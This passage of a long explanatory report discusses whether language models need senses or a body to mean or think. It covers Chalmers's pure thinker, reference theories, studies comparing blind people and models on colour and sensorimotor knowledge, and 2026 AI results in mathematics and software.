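The story also contains a prediction about performance, which has held up poorly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible answers to questions about building a coconut catapult. In its retelling, the octopus might fool the castaways forever. Bender and Koller could reply that today's chatbots have been trained on countless stories about bears, and that post-training adds human judgments to the text. Both points are true, but the first weakens their argument. If enough text would have taught the octopus what to do about a bear, it failed because it had overheard too little, not because it had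 overheard only words. This still leaves the claim that the octopus would mean nothing by its advice, even if the advice were always good.

### The pure thinker

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, set out the critics' argument in three lines:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

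Chalmers argues against the second line. He takes it as a claim about every possible thinker: anything that thinks must have been able to sense at that time or earlier. He defines sensing broadly, so that it includes any of receiving input from the environment, having sensory experience, using picture-like representations, or being aware of one's own body. This makes his task harder, because a counterexample has to lack all of these. Aristotle and Aquinas offer him some support, since both thought that people need senses in order to think but allowed that God and the angels do not.

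Chalmers's counterexample is a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm his own existence. Chalmers says the floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has working eyes and skin, even though he isn't using them. No known person is a better example, not even Helen Keller. Chalmers thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think.

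He therefore asks us to imagine an artificial system that has no senses and thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument then runs:

1. We can conceive of such a system, at least at first sight, without contradiction.
2. Anything we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless something specific defeats the inference.
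3. None of the known candidates defeats it.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and thought does not require senses.

Chalmers spends most of his effort on the third step. Each candidate is a theory that ties thought to something outside pure reasoning, and each time he accepts that the theory holds for some thoughts but denies that it holds for all of them.

- Strong concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or sensory representation is part of every concept. Chalmers finds this convincing for "red" but not for "two". He reads the psychological evidence as favouring representations that belong to no particular sense, above all in mathematics. He adds that Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the strong view for people, allows that an AI might have concepts of another kind.
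- Strong externalism is the view that every thought consists partly of relations to the thinker's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a good case that nobody can have the concept of water without some connection to water. Chalmers sees no similar case for the thought that two plus two is four.
- On the strong extended-mind view, all thinking partly consists of using external tools such as notebooks. Chalmers and Andy Clark devised the best-known argument for extended minds, and it works by comparing a notebook with ordinary memory. It therefore takes for granted that some thinking happens without tools.
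- Strong embodiment and strong enactivism make bodily processes, or bodily action, part of all thinking. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may require mental acts, but doubts that it requires the ability to move anything.

The last reply does not answer the enactivist argument about having something to lose, because that argument concerns self-maintenance and Chalmers treats enactivism as a theory about movement. He says he has not dealt with arguments that thought requires biology, so an enactivist can accept everything he says about arms and legs and still deny that the sealed system thinks.

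### From conceivable to possible

The second step of the argument is the weakest. In 1750 most chemists regarded water as an element. They could easily conceive of water without hydrogen, and since nobody had yet identified hydrogen, nobody could have named a defeater. By Chalmers's principle they should have concluded that water without hydrogen was possible. It isn't, because water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so a liquid without hydrogen would not be water.

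Chalmers accepts that thinking might turn out to have a hidden essence, as water did, and that this essence might involve the senses. His conclusion is therefore only as secure as our present understanding of what thinking is. That understanding may still be at an early stage, like chemistry in 1750, when chemists did not yet know what water was made of.

Chalmers also argues, more ambitiously, that "thinking" does not work like "water". If a Martian judges, wonders and draws conclusions, it thinks, whatever goes on inside it. Someone could reserve the word for creatures with the human essence and call the Martian's activity "schminking", but Chalmers doubts the difference would matter much. This is persuasive, but it makes the appeal to conceivability almost redundant. If thinking is whatever plays a certain role in reasoning, and the role can be filled without senses, it follows directly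 that a system can think without senses. People who hold the constitutive claim deny that thinking is just a role, and imagining a Martian gives them no reason to change their minds.

It is also unclear whether we succeed in conceiving of a pure thinker. Imagine a sealed machine whose states follow a pattern that matches arithmetic. A pocket calculator's states do that too, but few people would say it has thoughts about numbers. We need to know what makes the sealed machine different, which is Harnad's question again. Chalmers is sympathetic to the answer that some concepts get their content from their role in reasoning. For example, a state means "and" if the system moves from "A and B" to A and to B separately, and from the two of them back to "A and B". This answer is most plausible for logic and arithmetic, because many philosophers of mathematics think a number is nothing more than its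 place in a structure.

Beyond arithmetic, Chalmers sees no obvious obstacle to a pure thinker having the concepts "I", "exist", "cause", "law", "chance" and "truth". It could think that it exists, or that something other than itself causes its thoughts. It could frame structural scientific hypotheses, such as that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it could also observe its own thinking, it might develop a small science of its thoughts.

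These structural hypotheses face a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against a similar theory of scientific knowledge. Suppose I say only that some things in the world are related in a certain pattern. Given enough things, you can always define relations among them that fit the pattern, so I have said little more than how many things there are. Chalmers's pure thinker avoids this by specifying that the relations are causal or lawful. This reply depends heavily on whether a being that has never observed or affected anything can have the concept of a cause. Ma and Narayanan hold that understanding causes requires interaction, so on their view such a being could not.

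Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns an imagined being whose history we can invent. It counts against the constitutive claim because it describes a thinker with no body or senses. It counts much less against the developmental claim, as an engineer would understand it, because the pure thinker starts out able to think and Chalmers does not say how anyone could train one.

### What language adds

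A pure thinker would lack many ordinary concepts. Chalmers thinks it could not fully grasp red, pain or loudness, or bodily activities such as walking and dancing. He compares it to Mary in the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. A pure thinker might know how colours relate mathematically without knowing what red looks like. It could also describe space with equations, but would not understand it the way someone who has looked across a room does.

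A language model differs from a pure thinker because it receives and produces text. Chalmers therefore considers a second imaginary being, the "pure thinker/talker", which also understands and uses language but has no other senses. Other people's words give it access to much that the pure thinker lacks.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | With language added |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, cause, "I" | Yes | Yes |
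| Barack Obama, water | Only through a description, such as "the stuff with these properties" | Yes, through what people write about them |
| Red, painful, dancing | At best their structure | Partly, by relying on people who have the full concept |
| "That", said of a particular thing | Only its own thoughts, if it can observe them | Also the words it receives, and things a speaker has picked out |

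Whether a being that takes in only text has a sense depends on the definition. By Chalmers's broad definition, text is input from the environment, so reading is a sense and the critics' first premise is false. A critic can require something richer, such as sensory experience, but then has to explain why thought needs it. An image file is a long string of numbers, which someone could type into a text-only model. Chalmers finds it puzzling that the same numbers should give one system sensory concepts when they arrive as an image but give another none when they arrive as text. He tentatively suggests that a text-only model may be capable of a kind of sensing too.

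### Words with a history

When the thinker/talker learns about Obama from newspaper articles, its word "Obama" refers to a man it has never met. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain how this could happen, drawing on work by Putnam and Saul Kripke. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing about anyone. A logic student, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read one short sentence about him, which was false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is also a false claim about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

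Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself, not because of anything in Luke's head. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still talk about elms when they say "elm", because they rely on others who can tell the difference. This view, called externalism about reference, suggests an answer to Bender and Koller. The text that goes into a language model is more than form, because each word in it has a history of people using it for things in the world.

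Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to the linguistic community or is more like the ants. Kripke held that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. In his example, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* argues that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only with this kind of intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very undemanding. Small children refer to things without having any thoughts about linguistic communities, and we should not ask more of a model than of a child. But a model would still need some intention, and it is an open question whether language models have any.

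Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. That intuition may depend on what else we know about Izzy, who has a human brain and wants to get out. A reader who doubts that a language model wants anything can accept that Izzy's words refer to things without accepting that the model's words do.

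Whether a word refers is also a narrow question. The word "Peano" in a printed encyclopaedia refers to Peano, but the encyclopaedia is not thinking about him. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything when it uses the word. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question: whether a system could learn the relation between words and meanings. A model's words might stand in that relation even if the model never learned what the relation is.

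### Meaning from training

A language model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the vector grounding problem, which is whether any of these vectors are about things in the world or only about patterns in text. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation may connect to sensory images, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, to a database of facts, or to the thing it represents. They argue that only the last of these, referential grounding, solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another without explaining what makes the second one about anything.

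Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Engineers fit millions of people with it at birth and train a neural network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to barking, fur and the pull of a lead far more richly than any text-only model could. But it would never have interacted with a dog, and like a text-only model it would have only data that people produced by dealing with the world. They accept that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

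Their own account sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A selection process, such as evolution or training, must also have preserved the state because it carries that information. The second condition rules out smoke, which doesn't mean anything and cannot be mistaken, whereas a state selected to track fires can be wrong, for instance when it responds to steam.

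Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly, since the people who wrote the text deal with the world. Most of us, too, know about enriched uranium only through other people's words. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. Suppose raters reward true answers, and an internal state survives this training because it tracks which city is the capital of which country. Then the state has the function of tracking capitals, and when the model gets one wrong, it misrepresents the world. In a post about the published version of the paper, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, because this helps them predict the next move.

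False answers can please raters too, so the state's job might be to track what raters will approve of. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs. A frog snaps at flies but also at any small dark thing that moves, so it is hard to say which of the two its visual system has the job of detecting. Automatic checks help in some areas, such as programming, where code either passes its tests or fails. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents something very simple, because they do not claim that representing the world amounts to having a mind.

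Cojocariu (2023) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that grounding happens when an organism encounters a world that matters to it, and that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. This is close to the enactivist view, and it depends on the claim that only a living thing can have concerns of its own.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. A text-only model can meet both conditions. A language model that passes instructions to a separate robot controller gains no meaning from the robot, because the robot's successes and failures did not shape the model's internal states. This would change if the whole system were trained together. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements, and training preserves some of their internal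 states because these help the movements succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider these models some of the most interesting new cases. A body could therefore give a system new ways to mean things.

### Meaning something and being good at something

A language model's lack of senses, then, is not enough to show that its words are meaningless. A critic also has to show that the model lacks something else, such as intentions or a life of its own. Defenders' accounts of how a text-trained model could refer to things in the world are incomplete too, because each relies on people with senses who wrote the text or judged the answers. None explains how a mind without senses could refer to things without that help.

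None of this shows that a model without senses could be generally intelligent. Referring to something requires little knowledge of it. Luke refers to Peano even though the one thing he thinks he knows about him is wrong, and a city-dweller can refer to elms all her life without being able to find one in a park. If a model's word "elm" refers to elms in the same way, we still wouldn't know whether the model could identify an elm, look after one or predict which way it will fall.

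A lack of meaning also doesn't imply a lack of capability. Harnad wrote in a footnote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to explain the mind. If ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance that AI researchers wanted, those researchers would have no reason to require that the symbols mean anything, although he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) goes further and argues that, however capable a model is, meaning and responsibility remain entirely with the people who read its output, because only they can be held to what it says. A model could therefore diagnose a disease in an elm without meaning anything, in Fenoglio's sense.

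## What can be learned about the physical world from language alone?

Even if a language model's words refer to things in the world, the model may know very little about those things. Experiments can help show how much a system could learn by reading. Psychologists started by studying people born blind, who have to learn about colour almost entirely from what other people say and write.

### Colour without sight

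Blind people can learn more about colour from language than the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought. He believed that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour, and that someone who learned to say marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" meant how a marigold feels. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites earlier work with Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that only physical things have colours and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, and that a stare lasts longer than a peek.

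Kim, Elli and Bedny tested whether blind people learn what things look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If so, they should agree with sighted people most about the features that are easiest to put into words. The researchers recruited 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles of similar animals, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour.

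For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. They then calculated the correlation between the groups, which is 1 if the groups agree completely about which pairs are more alike and 0 if their answers are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. The guess about descriptions predicts the opposite, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with the same one or two words, but their shape labels were long and varied from person to person.

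The blind participants' answers suggest that they had inferred each animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all of them said pigeons have feathers, as expected of a bird. But half said hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a mammal, while almost all the sighted participants said hippos have skin. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inferring appearance this way works badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

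Locke would have explained the results differently. Blind people have felt round and long things, so they can connect a description of a shape to experience, but they have no experience to connect to the word "white". Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. This explanation fits a result in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, where blind and sighted people differed most over animals, and blind people gestured as readily as sighted people about things they could handle. Another possibility is that people rarely mention the colours of animals because everyone around them can see those colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a reply that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

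Two years later, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) went beyond facts about particular objects by asking blind and sighted adults how likely it was that two things of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Blind participants were less likely to know which colour a thing usually has, but both groups thought that two lemons would probably match and two cars probably would not. Both also expected manufactured things to match when their colour serves a purpose, as it does for stop signs. The groups gave similar answers about invented objects too. Barratt, in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, takes this to show that blind people can apply what they know about colour to things they have never heard of.

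Participants also had to explain why things are the colours they are. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as sighted people* (2021) gives the example of polar bears, which might be white to blend in with the snow or black to absorb heat. Someone who gives the second answer has the fact wrong but still understands that an animal's colour can help it survive.

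Some of what blind people know about colour seems to influence them less than it influences sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. In another experiment, which Kim, Elli and Bedny describe, blind people who knew that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar two things were.

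Blind people can touch, hear and smell, so these studies cannot show what language teaches by itself. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues therefore asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair only one had a reason to be colourful.

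Blind people, sighted people and the model all gave more colours to the objects that had a reason to be colourful. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of sighted people, compared with 0.72 between two groups of sighted people. The model's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. Hauptman and colleagues also compared estimates of how much more colourful one object in each pair was than the other. Here the model resembled the blind participants (0.60) but not reliably the sighted ones (0.23), perhaps because sighted people were partly remembering particular books and sweets. When asked to justify its estimate for the manual, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", a phrasing it had presumably learned from the writing of people who had looked at manuals.

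### Asking models about smell and movement

Colour is only a small part of what people learn through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words for nine qualities, of which the study used seven, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine each thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or the torso.

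The researchers put these questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When asked about the senses and movement, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers reworded the questions to ask how much humans experience each thing.

People don't fully agree with one another on such questions, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match them perfectly. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how closely a model's ratings match a person's with how closely one person's ratings match another's. They counted a model as having no deficit on a question if they found no credible evidence that it agreed with people less well than people agree with each other. Testing four models on seven questions about general qualities gave 28 comparisons, and there were 24 more for the senses and 20 for movement.

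| Questions about | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Comparisons with no deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which OpenAI pretrained on images as well as text, so they may not show what can be learned from language alone. For the same reason, Hauptman and colleagues' experiment was not a pure test of language, although they gave GPT-4 only text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone, together had a deficit in 8 of 14 comparisons on the general qualities and in all 22 on the senses and movement.

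Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. It improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely tied to vision, including touch, since people can often see how a thing would feel. How strongly a quality was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement. For Google's models, the figure was only 26%, and Gemini, which had also learned from images, failed every comparison on the senses and movement. The newer model in each pair probably also differed from the older one in other ways, such as size, and the companies published too little for anyone to separate the causes.

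Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was harder than the senses. People may write less about how they move than about what they perceive, which would mean only that the training text left out something that somebody could in principle write down. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which would support the developmental claim.

### Comparing whole patterns

A model could get many single ratings roughly right and still have a poor idea of how things resemble one another. Both pasta and roses smell, but pasta is far more like noodles. Xu and colleagues tested for this with representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of similarities in one set of ratings with the pattern in another. It has three steps:

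1. Treat each word's ratings as coordinates, so that every word becomes a point in space.
2. Measure the distance between every two words, separately for people and for the model.
3. Rank the distances in each set from shortest to longest, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose people and two models rate three words on smell and taste, from 0 to 5. The numbers below are made up. Each cell in the upper half gives the smell rating, then the taste rating.

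| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Noodles | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Roses | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Distance from pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance from noodles to roses | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Distance from pasta to roses | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The distances come from Pythagoras' theorem. In people's ratings, noodles and roses differ by 2 for smell and by 4 for taste, so the distance between them is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. Model A's ratings are mostly lower than people's, but its distances are in the same order as theirs, so the correlation is 1. Model B rates the smell of roses almost as people do, but it puts pasta next to roses and far from noodles. The correlation between its distances and people's is −0.5.

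Xu and colleagues used the ratings from each model and each human rater as coordinates to measure how alike things seem, based on all seven general qualities, all six senses or, for movement, all five parts of the body. For OpenAI's models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general qualities, but about 0.2 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. OpenAI's models therefore reproduced fairly well which things seem alike to the senses, even though GPT-3.5 failed every comparison on individual senses.

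### Newer models

The four models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced all of them several times. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In their main experiments, they used only abstract words and asked the models to list whatever properties or situations came to mind, instead of asking for ratings. A person who hears "art" may think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

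In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted these properties into four categories: things people perceive or do, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere associations between words. Re-sorting some of them by hand hardly changed the results. For each category, the researchers then checked whether the nouns for which people most often listed such properties were also those for which the models did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models' answers resembled each other much more than they resembled people's, with more word associations and fewer emotions than people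 listed.

The gap was much smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 things, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76, not far below the 0.89 for people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. So models can often tell how a word relates to the senses or feelings when asked, but they don't bring this up the way people do.

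The low figure of 0.37 is weaker evidence about the physical world than it looks. On average, the models mentioned things people perceive or do about as often as people did, though for different words, and what they most clearly mentioned less was emotions. The figures for people come from comparing the average answers of whole groups, so a single person might also score well below 0.97. The first experiment also compared models working in English with people who had answered in German. Finally, developers train assistants to explain things clearly, which may lead a model to offer synonyms for "justice" where a person would remember being treated unfairly.

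Fine-tuning can also easily remove some of the mismatch between model and human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and movement. The model's correlation with human ratings, measured by representational similarity analysis, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

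This could mean that the model learned what things feel like from people's ratings of about 2,400 words, or that it already had much of the information and learned how to report it. Two results favour the second explanation. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the model's English ratings for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. And before the extra training, the model's ratings for vision were slightly negatively correlated with people's. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because any model that can describe a sunset has read that people see sunsets. However, training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form helped much less, so part of the gain may come from practice at rating.

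### Structure that text does contain

Researchers had found signs of physical knowledge in text-only models well before this. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues showed that the way such models represent colour words partly matches how people see colours, with similar colours close together. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few written examples that paired colour words with the numbers computers use for colours, or direction words with positions on a grid. The largest models could often extend the pattern to words missing from the examples. A model shown which position counted as "left" could pick out "right", even when the researchers rotated the whole grid. It had evidently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a particular space.

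In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar structure in thousands of concepts, most of them ordinary objects. They gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. LLaMA3-70B, an open model, got 80% right after seeing one example of the task and 89% after 24. The researchers then recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, and compared these states to measure how similar its representations of different concepts were.

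They checked these similarities against the choices of people who were shown pictures of three objects and asked to pick the odd one out. The model's internal states predicted 52% of the choices, compared with 43% for an older method based on word statistics and 33% for guessing. A model trained to predict text had therefore learned quite a lot about which things strike people as similar when they see them.

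This is consistent with the results on smell and movement. Text contains a lot of information about what kind of thing something is, and its kind predicts much of its appearance, as it did for the blind people who sorted animals. Text contains less about how heavy a jug is or which muscles tighten when you lift it. A model can therefore correctly rate a hippo as more like a rhino than a heron, but be much less reliable about what people do with each part of their body.

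Xu, Zhang and colleagues also compared 67 language models. Those that did well at naming things had similar internal structures, while the weak ones each differed in their own way. The closer a model's structure was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did on various other tests of language and reasoning. The strong models may be similar because there are far fewer correct ways to represent how things relate than incorrect ones.

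*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, had made the bolder proposal that models trained on text and models trained on images are becoming more alike because both learn from the same world. The researchers gave pictures to image models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as neighbours. Better language models matched the image models more closely. But the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers were unsure whether this result was strong or weak. The agreement among language models does not settle the question, because those models all learned from similar text and could share the same gaps. The odd-one-out test is more relevant because people made those choices by sight.

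If Huh and colleagues are right, a system trained only on text and one trained only on images would form much the same model of the world, at least where their sources overlap, and neither would need a body to do so. But images and captions overlap more than most data do, because someone looked at each image to write its caption. Even then, captions generally don't include the weight of the objects shown.

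### When is a mismatch a mistake?

Most of these studies score a model by how closely it matches people. That is a reasonable way to study human concepts but a poor way to measure intelligence, because an answer can differ from the majority's without being wrong. When Kim, Elli and Bedny asked what covers a shark, 75% of sighted participants said skin and 55% of blind participants said scales. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. The blind participants who said scales had probably reasoned that a shark is a fish, which gave them a more accurate answer than most sighted participants got from knowing what sharks look like.

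Models cannot always be excused in this way. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked models how much human beings experience a flower by smell, and the models often got the answer wrong. A low rating would be true of a model's own experience, but the question was about people. Some of these mistakes could matter in practice. A model that misjudges which tasks need a strong grip might recommend the wrong jar to somebody with arthritis.

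Still, such a mistake shows ignorance, and an intelligent person can be ignorant of many things. The blind participants who said hippos have fur had reasoned well from what they knew. To decide whether a model lacks intelligence, we would want to know whether it draws sensible conclusions from what it has read and corrects itself when it learns more. Comparing its ratings with people's doesn't directly test either ability. Someone who counts a feel for weight and texture as part of intelligence will disagree, but that is a disagreement about the definition of intelligence, which correlations with human ratings can't settle.

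A close match between a model's ratings and people's would also prove little. GPT-4o-mini's ratings came much closer to people's after the extra training, although it had never smelled or lifted anything. If Chalmers is right that text can convey the structure of colour without conveying what red looks like, a model could match people perfectly and still lack that part of the concept. Having the information that people use their hands to open jars also doesn't enable a system to open one.

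The evidence better supports the weaker claim that senses or a body make learning easier. Xu, Peng and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Kelli, who had never seen a colour, had learned what colour is by the age of four from what the people around her said. But she also had hands, ears and a brain that evolved in animals with eyes, so nobody can tell from her case which of these helped her learn from so much less language.

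## How do systems without bodies compare with robots in 2026?

Language models can prove theorems and repair programs without knowing how objects feel to the touch, and since 2025 they have become very good at both. Robots have also improved, but much less evenly. These results can test the practical claim and the developmental claim, which predicts that systems without bodies will be narrow and brittle, but they can hardly test the constitutive claim.

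### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. Each has an answer that a computer can check, and the hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

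Epoch now also tests models on problems that nobody has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and a system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget.

Models have also solved open problems outside such tests. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred lesser-known problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results it had not put into Lean, a proof checker, could contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #196* reported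 in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had together proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant.

Some cognitive scientists would not have expected this. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily experience, and that addition, for instance, extends the experience of putting things into a pile. That may well be how people learn to understand addition, but a system without a body can now do research in number theory. A defender of the developmental claim can reply that the system inherited these ideas from mathematicians with bodies, but that reply weakens the claim, as it did with the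 theorem-prover imagined earlier.

### Software and research

METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this "time horizon" from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

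Lee points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while office work often depends on other people and has goals that change. OpenAI's measurements of its own research support his point. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 35% of jobs launching one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is widening.

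*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published on 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress on tasks that a computer can check continued to be exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on an account in MIT Technology Review. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

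This weakness is the best recent evidence for the view that systems without bodies are brittle, but it has a simpler explanation. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on code because a computer can check each attempt, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good one. If the lack of a body were the cause, we might expect the weakness to be worst in tasks that involve bodies or physical objects. Instead, it seems to depend on how hard the answer is to check. For example, neither writing a program nor judging a philosophical argument requires handling objects, but the judgment is harder to check.

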